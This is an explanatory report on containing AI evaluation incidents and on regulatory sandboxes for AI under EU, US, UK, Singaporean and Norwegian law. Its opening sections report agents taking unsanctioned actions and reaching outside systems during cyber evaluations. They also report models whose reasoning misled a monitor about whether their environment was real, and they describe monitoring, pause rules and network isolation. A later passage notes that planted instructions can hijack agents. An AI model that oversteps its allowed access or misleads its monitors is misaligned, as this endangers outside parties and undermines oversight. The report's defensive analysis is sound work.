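AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see what the models could do. Its *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by one model. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and no agent escaped the sandbox. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and concluded that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time. The council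 could adopt a similar rule, under which an approval lapses whenever the supplier changes the model.

An incident can involve several failures, so an investigator who stops at the first sufficient cause may miss a fault that reappears elsewhere. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the setting was more at fault than the model's conduct. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. In the company's view, fixing the setting would have prevented the incidents but would not have corrected the models' conduct.

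### OpenAI's changes and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response, much of which is designed in case any single barrier fails. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for work that runs model-written code. It has also separated riskier work from the internet, with controls designed so that compromising one part is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

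OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. For the more capable Astra models, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. OpenAI had already monitored much of its work, but not the evaluations in the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the outside breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved its monitoring.

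When the system detects a concern, it is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot confirm that an alert is false within 30 minutes of being paged, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule is useful mainly because it makes teams pause a run when they are uncertain. Without it, a team with a deadline could let the run continue while investigating, even though nobody had decided to take that risk. The rule also gives a junior engineer who stops an expensive run a reason she can point to the next morning.

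Half an hour is still a long time for software that can take many actions a minute, and it doesn't include the time before the alert. At AISI, staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days before it, so detecting the activity sooner would have helped much more than responding faster. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation itself.

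OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. Anthropic already uses a form of this in its own evaluations, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When a detector flags an attempt to escape or an unexpected internet connection, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic stops suit short, cheap runs like the council's, which a tester can repeat if the alarm proves false. A false alarm wastes more work when a run has taken weeks. In either case, the tester has to report the stopped runs, because leaving them out would make the agent look better behaved than it was.

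A pause rule also depends on people taking alerts seriously. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments, which stayed in use longer than they should have. At OpenAI, a team had noticed signs of trouble in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant those signs were. The company is now writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

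These safeguards take substantial computing power and time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it covers. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in August it was holding back its largest planned run. A small evaluator would find comparable delays harder to manage, which is a reason to give it simpler protection that needs fewer resources, such as removing network access entirely.

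### Anthropic's search of past runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 past runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents across six runs, the earliest dating from April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

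Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester who watched 1,000 runs chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of seeing none of the six. Because four of the six came from the same evaluation, checking each evaluation's network setting once would have been far more efficient than watching a random sample of runs.

The review also missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR, and among them was a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

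Finding the four known cases again is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show how well the search would detect a different kind of incident. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor would have missed its most worrying case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A reviewer should therefore compare that reasoning with a record of the actual network connections. If Anthropic had stored a verified network status with every run, it could have looked up most of the runs it needed instead of searching for them.

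### The case for disconnecting completely

The surest way to keep an agent away from outside systems is to give it no connection to them. An inspector can confirm that a machine has no network connection far more easily than judge whether 20 permitted addresses are safe in combination. Fully disconnecting the machine also protects outsiders from mistakes in allowlists and passwords, and from many undiscovered software flaws. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended.

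Inspect can run offline if the tester downloads its tools and software images beforehand, and it can check that the images are present before the first case starts. The tester then has to bring in security updates by hand. More importantly, full disconnection requires a copy of the model on the disconnected machines. A developer has one, as does anyone using a model with published weights, but a council that rents a model over the internet does not. The council can instead seal off the agent's working environment and leave only the outside program connected to the supplier. This gives most of the protection, but an inspector must also check the program that carries messages between that environment and the supplier.

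Testers can easily lose Inspect's safe default by accident. Inspect's generated configuration turns off network access, but a custom configuration replaces it entirely, and the underlying container software then allows outbound internet access unless the tester turns it off again. METR's strict level is safer in such cases because it does not start a test when it cannot apply one of its controls.

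Anthropic requires outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sandbox that can connect only to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved, since agents tend to look for ways around an impossible one. Every prompt must state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no internet access. If the sandbox is misconfigured and allows access, that claim would be false and might mislead the model about where it is, but the instruction would still apply.

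Anthropic allows exceptions for evaluations that need the internet, if it and the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. AISI also wants to keep some access for realism, but with finer controls. It seems better to start with no connections and require a reason for each one added, because forgetting to request access causes only a short delay, while forgetting to remove it may harm someone outside the test.

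Official guidance has so far dealt more with agents in use than with test environments. In May 2026, before developers disclosed the incidents, security agencies from five countries told organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency, according to the AI company TinyFish. In its August report, which is more specific to testing, AISI advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, to limit in advance how far it could get, and to monitor the run live.

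None of this advice is binding on private test environments. In August, ComplexDiscovery described controls such as network separation and continuous monitoring as recognised practice, not a settled legal standard of care, and US federal policy on such environments was still voluntary. For now, a buyer has to put its requirements in the contract. The council's contract should state who checks the connection before each run, who may stop a run, who may restart it, and how long the supplier keeps the logs. That period should be long, because Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

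## How regulatory sandboxes work in law

A contract can require a supplier to test in a certain way, but it gives neither the buyer nor the supplier any assurance about how a regulator will judge the result. A regulatory sandbox involves the regulator before release, and Articles 57 to 59 of the EU's AI Act set out how AI sandboxes work.

In this invented example, a company with 20 employees in an EU country has built software that recommends which housing-benefit claims a city should approve. This use makes the software high-risk under the Act, so the company will have to show that the software meets requirements on accuracy, data and human oversight, among others, before selling it. The company isn't sure how to do this, so it applies to its national sandbox.

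### The application and the plan

A company can apply to a sandbox jointly with a city that wants to use its software. Under *Article 58* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the European Commission must write detailed rules that guarantee applicants transparent and fair selection criteria and a decision within three months. Small firms pay nothing except exceptional costs. Participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effect across the EU.

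If the authority accepts the company, the two agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable, methods and requirements of the work. If the company also wants to try the software on live claims, the sandbox plan includes the plan for that trial.

The Act does not require a numerical threshold in the plan, but a company would be unwise to leave one out. Its protection from fines depends on having followed the plan, and it could hardly prove that if the plan said only "test the software for fairness". A better plan would have two caseworkers decide 1,000 past claims afresh, and would pass the software only if it wrongly recommended refusal in fewer than 1% of them.

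### Supervised testing and personal data

During the tests, the authority explains what the Act requires and helps the company identify risks and check whether its remedies work. If the software uses personal data, the data protection authority supervises that part of the testing.

The company wants to test on last year's claims, which contain tenants' incomes, illnesses and family circumstances. The city collected this information to pay benefits, and data protection law restricts its use for anything else. The European Commission's *Article 59* page lists ten conditions that a sandbox participant must meet to reuse such data. One is that the system must serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas, which include the quality of public services. A system that predicts which shoes people will buy would not meet this condition.

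The company must also need the data to meet one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. It has to keep the data in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can access, and delete it afterwards. It cannot share personal data created in the sandbox with outsiders. The authority publishes a short summary of the project. Other data protection duties still apply (*Recital 140*).

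One condition is that the processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people in the data. This protects a tenant from losing her benefit because of an experiment. Read literally, it would also stop the city from paying a tenant after the test showed that it had wrongly refused her claim.

The duty to delete the data makes the test hard to repeat. The company keeps its results and a detailed description of its methods, but an auditor who doubts an error rate two years later may have no claims left to check it against. The company could reduce this problem by having an independent tester repeat the main measurement before the deletion date.

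### Suspension, proof and exit

Suppose the tests show that the software often recommends refusing tenants whose income varies from month to month. The company must reduce the risk adequately. If it can't, the authority may suspend the test or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently. It must inform the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, of that decision.

At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and what the participants learned. If the company asks, the authority also provides written proof of the activities the company completed successfully. The company can use both documents in its conformity assessment, but neither certifies that its system complies. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires the bodies that check compliance to take the documents "positively into account", with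 the aim of speeding up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". A buyer should ask for the exit report as well as the proof, because the report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree.

| What the company gets | Where it stops |
|---|---|
| Guidance on how to meet the Act's requirements | It must still meet them before it sells the software |
| Written proof and an exit report | Neither document establishes that the software complies |
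| No administrative fines under the AI Act, if it keeps to the plan and terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith | The authority keeps its powers to order corrections and stop the test |
| No fines under another law, if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance | A regulator that took no part can still impose a fine |
| A legal basis for reusing some personal data | It must meet all ten conditions |

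The company also remains liable for damage. If a live test wrongly cuts off a tenant's benefit and she loses her flat, she can claim compensation under ordinary liability law, even if the company followed the plan exactly. The authority's approval protects the company only from action by the state. This seems sensible, since the tenant did not agree to the plan and had no say in its threshold.

The wording leaves it unclear whether existing providers can avoid fines, because the rule on liability covers "providers and prospective providers" while the condition for avoiding fines mentions only prospective ones. A company that already sells other AI systems would benefit from asking the authority how it interprets the condition before relying on the protection.

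### Real-world testing outside a sandbox

The company could test the software on live claims without joining the sandbox. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* requires the company to send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, and get its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. The test can last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it explains why.

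Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the software recommends. A city should therefore keep paying a tenant while a caseworker checks a recommendation to refuse a claim, because reopening the claim later wouldn't reverse an eviction. The company must report serious incidents, and inspectors may arrive unannounced. As in a sandbox, the company is liable for damage, but Article 60 doesn't protect it from fines or provide an exit report.

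Each person in the test must give informed consent. According to Holistic AI's *Article 61*, the company must first tell her, in clear terms:

- the purpose of the test and any inconvenience it may cause her
- the conditions of the test and how long she would take part
- that she may refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it
- how to ask for the reversal of a recommendation or decision
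- the test's EU-wide identification number and whom to contact

The company must date and document a test participant's consent and give her a copy. If she leaves the test, she can have her personal data deleted. The law makes an exception for law enforcement, where asking for consent might make the test impossible. In that case the test must not harm the people in it, and the tester must delete their data afterwards.

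Consent is a weaker safeguard when the request comes from the office that pays a tenant's rent, because she may agree for fear that refusing will count against her, whatever the form says. Consent can also distort the test result. Suppose the company asks 900 tenants who write the local language fluently and 100 who don't, and 80% of the first group but only 40% of the second agree. Less fluent tenants then make up about 5% of the participants, down from 10% of those asked, and 40 people are far too few to show that the error rate for their group is below 1%. Article 60 calls for special protection of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but does not mention language.

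Article 61's consent requirements refer only to tests outside a sandbox. For live tests inside one, the authority and the company agree on safeguards case by case. An authority that asked for less than Article 61 requires would have trouble explaining why its supervision makes consent less necessary.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended Article 60's rules on real-world testing to high-risk AI in more products, such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates this change to 2 August 2026. For products with their own approval systems, such as cars and aircraft, each country can decide whether to allow such tests, according to Holistic AI's *Article 60a*. A country must notify the Commission of its framework before allowing them.

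### The position in December 2026

The Act originally gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running. The omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Countries may share a sandbox, or join an existing one that gives them equivalent coverage, so the EU does not need 27 separate sandboxes.

Few countries were close to meeting the original deadline. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites a count for August 2025 in which only Spain had a sandbox in operation, five countries were setting one up, four had declared an intention to do so, and sixteen had communicated no plans. Spain's sandbox had hosted 12 high-risk systems. No newer count for the whole EU appears to be available, but the number of sandboxes in operation has probably risen since. The AI Office must publish a list of existing and planned sandboxes and keep it up to date.

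The Commission's detailed rules are late too. It published a draft in December 2025 and, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes* notice, took comments until 13 January 2026. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), sent its comments in March. The rules were still a draft in April, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) appeared, and the Commission does not seem to have adopted them by early December 2026. Until it does, applicants cannot count on the three-month decision or on recognition in other countries. The omnibus also requires the rules to cover the role of data protection authorities and coordination between countries.

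The new dates leave companies little time to prepare in a sandbox, because the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, four months after the sandbox deadline. If a national sandbox opened on the last permitted day and took three months to decide on the company's application, the company would get its answer a month before the duties began. Once they began, it could still test the software but couldn't sell it until it complied. A country that wants its sandbox to help companies prepare will have to open it well before August 2027.

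The omnibus also allows the AI Office to set up a sandbox at EU level. It would be open to systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms. Small and medium-sized firms would have priority.

### A Council Recommendation for other sandboxes

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation, which would not bind the member states, on common principles for regulatory sandboxes of every kind. According to the Commission's description on Europalov, a Norwegian website that follows EU law, the proposal concerns areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, so it would leave the AI Act's sandboxes unchanged. 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note on the proposal, records that the Commission prepared no impact assessment.

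The member states agreed on the text of the Recommendation in less than three months. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported the agreement on 4 December. Under the Recommendation, countries should set clear conditions on who may take part, who is liable and how a product leaves the sandbox for the market. They should also have procedures for stopping an experiment that fails or could cause harm. The Recommendation includes guidance on collecting and analysing the results, which matters if governments want to know whether their sandboxes work.

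Unlike the AI Act's rules, the Recommendation expects some sandboxes to grant temporary exemptions from legal requirements. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, therefore considers it more than administrative coordination, calling it "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". If a rule repeatedly causes problems in experiments, a government has grounds to rewrite it. The Recommendation isn't binding, so the extent of any simplification will depend on each country.

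### Sandboxes that suspend the rules

The AI Act's sandbox is a form of supervised compliance, in which the law stays the same and the authority helps the company meet it. Under a waiver, by contrast, the authority suspends or relaxes a rule for the participant. Suppose a company is developing software to assess benefit claims, and the law says that an official must make every decision to refuse one. In a supervised sandbox, the company would learn how to design the software so that officials can check its recommendations properly. With a waiver, the software could refuse claims by itself while the waiver lasted.

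The best-known federal proposal in the United States, the SANDBOX Act, takes the second approach. Senator Ted Cruz introduced it in September 2025. It would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that hold back its AI product. The company would first have to explain the benefits and how it would limit risks to consumers. The Office would pass the request to the agencies responsible for those regulations, and they would normally have 90 days to decide. If an agency did not reply, the Office would presume the agency had no objection. The company could appeal a refusal to the Office.

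A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for up to ten years in total. The Office would report to Congress every year and recommend which regulations to amend or repeal. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and does not appear to have left it by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

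Utah already has a smaller programme. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created an office that can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company. The agreement may reduce fines, give the company time to correct a violation before any penalty, and set out when the company must compensate users. It also limits the trial, for instance by number of users or by area, and states the safeguards. As enacted, the law allows 12 months for the trial and one 12-month extension. Every rule that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify still applies.

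| | EU AI Act sandbox | SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the rules | They stay, and the authority helps the company to meet them | Agencies waive or modify federal regulations | The state softens penalties or relaxes named rules |
| Who decides | The national authority | The agencies, with an appeal to the White House office | The state AI office, with the agencies concerned |
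| Length | Suited to the project; the authority may extend it | Two years, renewable up to ten | 12 months, with one extension |
| At the end | The product must comply | The company complies, or Congress changes the rule | The company complies, or the state changes the rule |

The two models overlap in practice. The EU shows some leniency by sparing participants from fines, and Utah attaches tests to its waivers. In January 2026, Utah announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew some prescriptions, on terms that included a doctor's review of the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Both models can also treat a regulator's silence as consent. Under Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, a test of up to six months can go ahead if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days, but the people in the test must agree to join. Under the SANDBOX Act, silence could help to remove a rule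 for two years.

### The arguments over design

Supporters say sandboxes let regulators learn about a technology they would otherwise encounter only after something had gone wrong. The AI Act requires national authorities to report every year on the results, incidents and lessons from their sandboxes, suggest changes to the law where relevant, and publish at least a summary. Critics can reply that the companies in a sandbox are unrepresentative, because a company with something to hide is unlikely to invite a regulator in. This limits what an authority can infer about the whole market, but it can still learn about its own rules. For example, if five careful companies all misread the same requirement, the requirement is probably unclear.

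Regulators can use a waiver to test whether a rule is needed at all, which they cannot do by supervising compliance. For example, if the law bars software from refusing benefits, nobody can find out whether it would do so as fairly as an official. A useful test requires somebody to choose the measure beforehand, compare the software's results with those of officials, and set the error rate at which the trial ends. Without these steps, regulators might learn only which companies want to keep their waivers, even after ten years.

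The other main reason for sandboxes is to help small firms. A large company can pay lawyers to interpret the Act, while one with 20 employees may give up on a product that would have been lawful. Free entry helps, but participation still takes months of staff time, and the authorities need staff too. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) names capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers as the three challenges for member states. A sandbox with room for 12 systems helps other companies only if the authority publishes its advice.

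One complaint about sandboxes is that they treat companies unequally. Two companies may make the same mistake, and only the one outside the sandbox pays a fine. Open admission on published criteria makes this fairer, and publishing the guidance lets competitors use what the participants learned. Waivers create a more serious inequality, because a participant can sell what its competitors may not. An agency could offer the same waiver to any company that meets the same conditions. But once most of the industry qualifies, the agency has in effect changed the rule, and it would be more honest to do so through the ordinary procedure.

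Critics use "deregulation by exception" to describe a government weakening protections one company at a time, without the public debate that repeal would require. This criticism is weak against the AI Act's sandboxes, where the requirements and the liability for damage still apply. It is much stronger against the SANDBOX Act, which lets waivers last up to ten years and presumes that an agency doesn't object if it misses the deadline to respond. Supporters can answer that many regulations predate AI and that an agency could still refuse, but an understaffed agency may miss the deadline without having judged the product safe. Shortening the limit and treating a missed deadline as a refusal would address most of this criticism and still allow experiments.

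Regulatory capture is a risk in both models. Officials who have spent a year helping a company may not want to conclude that its product is unsafe, particularly if ministers count successful exits from the sandbox. The AI Act adds to the pressure by requiring authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". However, a regulator that never sees a system before release depends on the developer's own account of it. A practical compromise is to have one team advise the company and another judge the results against a threshold set in the plan. Small countries may not have enough specialists for two teams and could borrow the second team from a neighbouring country.

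Competition between countries could make regulatory capture worse. The European Parliamentary Research Service warned that authorities will differ in capacity and that firms may choose the laxer sandboxes. Documents from the laxest sandbox would then count across the Union through mutual recognition, which saves a company from repeating the process in every country. Common rules for exit reports would help, especially if every report had to give the metric, the threshold, the sample size and the result. An official in another country could then see, for example, that a company had tested its software on only 60 claims.

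*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) makes a more general criticism. It describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and argues that this makes it less stable as regulation. Businesses do need to know which rules will apply when they finish a product, but sandboxes have had little chance to create uncertainty so far because so few exist. Lawmakers caused more uncertainty by moving the Act's main deadlines a few days before the first of them fell due.

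## What regulatory sandboxes have produced

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox for AI medical devices. British device rules date from 2002 and mostly assume that a device stays the same after approval. The MHRA opened the Airlock in spring 2024 to test how well those rules fit products whose behaviour varies with the data, the user or the latest update.

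Each company brings a product and an unresolved regulatory question, and the MHRA helps it plan the tests. Some tests take place on a computer and others in a hospital, where the AI processes real patients' data but doctors do not act on its output. In simulation workshops, regulators, clinicians and developers discuss scenarios without running the product.

### The Airlock's pilot

The MHRA's AI Airlock pilot ran until March 2025. The agency accepted five of 40 applications, and four companies finished, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025).

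One of them, AutoMedica, makes SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions using passages it retrieves from official treatment guidelines. In a test of 436 medical questions, it produced no hallucinations (invented statements), while a baseline model produced 23. SmartGuideline was clearly better, but even after an error-free test of that size, its true hallucination rate could be almost 0.7%. At that rate, a hospital that asked it 10,000 questions a year might get nearly 70 invented answers. The MHRA recommended that guidance encourage this kind of retrieval, and stressed monitoring after release because hallucinations may be rare in testing.

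Newton's Tree tested FAMOS, a dashboard that monitors other AI products in use. The test covered 180 reports at two hospital sites and showed that staff at one site were relying too heavily on the AI. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience all contributed. A test of the AI's accuracy would have missed this because the problem was how people used its answers.

The other two projects mostly raised further questions. Philips used a language model to generate 4,000 synthetic radiology reports, and the MHRA warned that a second model judging them might repeat the first model's errors instead of catching them. OncoFlow tried several ways of explaining an AI's output to different audiences, and workshop participants asked for clearer direction from the regulator. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) says the pilot's tests were done on compressed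 timelines and were a snapshot of longer validation work.

### TORTUS, from question to answer

The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA received 51 applications and accepted seven products, including TORTUS, which transcribes medical consultations and uses a language model to write the clinical notes. Its maker had certified it as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, on the basis that it only produces documentation. If such a product adds a diagnosis nobody mentioned, it may influence treatment, which is the role of a higher-class device. The company wanted to know how often this happens and whether its safeguards prevent it.

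TORTUS has two safeguards. The "Shell" compares the draft note with its sources and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The "Context Guardrail" screens the clinician's typed input to block instructions such as a request for a treatment plan.

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes the company's account of its tests. A program split each note into short passages and searched the consultation for support for each one. A language model then flagged any unsupported passage that it judged could change a diagnosis or prescription, or otherwise affect a clinical decision. If it flagged even one, the whole note counted as out of scope. For example, the model flagged a statement that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos, because it could steer a doctor away from diagnosing the right lung disease.

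The company ran this test on simulated consultations, each with a risky typed prompt added, and on 580 real ones. For the real consultations, it ran the different settings in the background, so the doctors' own notes did not change.

| Safeguards on | Simulated notes out of scope | Real notes out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
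| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked both in the simulation and on real notes. The Guardrail helped in the simulation but had no statistically significant effect on real notes, probably because doctors rarely try to manipulate their own note-taking software. This result is no reason to remove the Guardrail, because ordinary use is a poor test of a defence against attack. But a developer who tested only with hostile prompts would have overestimated the Guardrail's everyday value.

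The product therefore does stray outside its purpose, and the Shell roughly halves the problem. TORTUS handled at least 53,681 consultations in one week of the study. If 20% of notes had the problem, more than 10,000 notes a week would be affected. Many of the flagged passages may be harmless, and clinicians must review each note before saving it. But participants in the MHRA's workshops expected reviewers to become less careful as they came to trust a product, and a reviewer who skims is likely to miss a plausible sentence about asbestos.

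These percentages depend heavily on the judge. The company had hoped to agree a marking guide at a workshop and have clinicians use it to label notes, but the workshop did not produce one. The company used an AI judge instead, partly because it was short of time. The measure also favours the Shell, because the judge looks only at unsupported statements, which the Shell removes. A note that left out a patient's allergy would not count as out of scope. The MHRA advised on the approach, but the company ran every test and analysed the results itself.

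The project also did not establish how much drift should move a product into a higher class. TORTUS's *first AVT certified UKCA Class IIa* reports that the product has since been certified in the next class up, where an outside body checks the maker's evidence. It is unclear whether the Airlock results prompted that step.

### The other six products

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers the whole group.

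| Product | Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nu, a weight-loss coaching chatbot | When does a wellness product become a medical device? | Workshop | Participants became more concerned when it interpreted a person's own blood tests; disclaimers made little difference |
| Safe Summarisation, for hospital discharge summaries | How can the maker update it safely? | Workshop and product tests | A plan that blocks an update if measures such as the hallucination rate miss their thresholds |
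| PANProfiler Colorectal, for cancer slides | Does a better version need a new assessment? | Workshop and product tests | The new version improved without a change of purpose or risk, but guidance did not clearly settle the question |
| Octopath, for cancer slides | What is the right comparison if AI sees more than experts do? | Workshop | It reportedly found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, so their count may be a poor answer key |
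| Eye2Gene, for genetic eye disease | How can a maker monitor a product with few patients? | Workshop | A statistically significant change may not matter clinically |
| DeepX AI, for skin lesions | How can a maker find and fix bias across skin tones? | Workshop | Good overall scores can hide poor results for one group; the use of foreign or synthetic data remains open |

Four of the seven products were only discussed in workshops. A workshop can show that experts disagree about a rule, which helps regulators, but it gives no evidence of how safely a product works. A hospital told that a product "went through the Airlock" should ask how it was assessed.

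The discussions exposed a difficulty with numerical limits. Some of the MHRA's expert advisers wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy themselves. Participants preferred a measure that combined how often errors occur with how serious they are. The housing council's 1% limit also ignores how serious errors are, so a misstatement that costs a tenant £5 counts the same as one that makes her lose her flat.

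### What changed in the rules

The Airlock has so far produced more recommendations than rules. Its second phase ended with 31 recommendations for the MHRA, manufacturers and the bodies that approve devices. These include issuing clearer guidance on when software counts as a medical device and on how to show that human oversight still works after months of use.

The Airlock came closest to producing a legal change on predetermined change control plans. These plans let a manufacturer agree future updates, and the evidence each will need, in advance instead of seeking approval every time. British law had no formal provision for them during the tests, and participants called this a significant barrier. While the MHRA was writing up the results, the government published draft regulations that would introduce such plans. The Airlock may have prompted this, but the MHRA had already published principles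 for the plans, so it may have refined a change that was coming anyway. The draft provisions exclude Class I devices, the class TORTUS was in when it joined.

The research agency Woodnewton independently evaluated the second phase and found that participants were very satisfied with how the MHRA ran it. Their most consistent complaint was that the whole sector needed clearer guidance. Technical experts thought testing needed six to twelve months, but the entire engagement lasted six. The health department has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026, which should ease the time pressure.

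On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service, opened a separate Airlock for mental health products. According to the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), it is part of a programme funded by the Wellcome charity and will study what evidence regulators and health services should require. The agency cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot for help with their mental health or wellbeing. Medical device law may cover some of these products but not others, the same problem that arose with the weight-loss coach. The new Airlock is still taking applications and has no results.

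### Singapore's outside testers

Singapore started with specialist testing firms rather than a regulator's questions. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's digital regulator, began pairing them with organisations that use generative AI. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes 17 applications and 16 testers. Nearly all the applications were already in use, and the testers had to examine each application as a whole, not just its language model. They seldom used standard benchmarks, except to test for harmful content, because no public benchmark covers a bank's internal documents or an airport's shops.

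One pair tested software that Changi General Hospital uses to summarise colonoscopy reports and recommend when a patient should return. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the testing firm, SoftServe, compared the software's output with experts' answers on about 100 past records. It checked eight extracted facts, such as the number and size of polyps, as well as the recommendation. Sometimes the recommendation was right although a fact was wrong. This can happen when the wrong fact doesn't affect the advice, for example when a patient has enough polyps to need an early check-up whatever their size. Testing only the recommendations would have missed these errors, and the same error could harm a patient whose return date depends on polyp size.

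The work took about 30 hours, so a small organisation could do something similar. But 100 records are too few to check a strict limit on errors. Even if the system got all of them right, its true error rate could still be almost 3%, and the testers suggested that predicting real-world accuracy might take 1,000 examples.

The results are confidential, so nobody outside the pair can learn the hospital's score. The organisers did not seek access to any participant's results. Confidentiality probably made companies more willing to join, since a poor score could not embarrass them. As a result, the pilot offers good evidence on how to test but almost none on how well the 17 applications performed.

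AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency quickly began turning the pilot's lessons into guidance by consulting on a voluntary "Starter Kit" for testing applications. The kit at first covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attacks. The pilot became a permanent sandbox, which had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That month the government announced an accreditation programme for testers. Accreditation shows a buyer that the tester is competent, but it doesn't mean the product passed. AI Verify Foundation also says the sandbox gives no regulatory approval.

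A separate four-month sandbox with Google tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. *AI Agents* (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2026) reports that one agent found faults deliberately planted in government websites and that another could guide people through applications for social assistance. The most prominent security risk was that planted instructions could hijack an agent. The agency suggests approval before higher-risk actions and review after reversible ones.

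### A welfare agency in Norway's sandbox

Norway's data protection authority runs a sandbox that deals mainly with legal questions. One of its first participants was NAV, the national labour and welfare administration, which wanted to predict how long a person's sick leave would last. The forecast would help staff decide whether to call a meeting with the person and their employer.

In their January 2022 exit report, the authority and NAV concluded that existing law allowed NAV to use such a model to support its staff's decisions. They were much less sure that the law allowed NAV to train the model on past claimants' records, a legal uncertainty that no accuracy test would have revealed. Lawmakers also learned of a specific gap to fill, and any other public body with old case files could learn from the finding without joining the sandbox.

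### Whether sandboxes work

The best quantitative evidence comes from financial technology. In a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied the British financial regulator's sandbox. The regulator admits firms in successive groups, so the researchers could compare changes in funding after entry with changes at firms that had not entered. Firms that entered raised 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any. The researchers suggest that investors learned more about a firm from its entry, and that entry reduced the cost and uncertainty of regulation.

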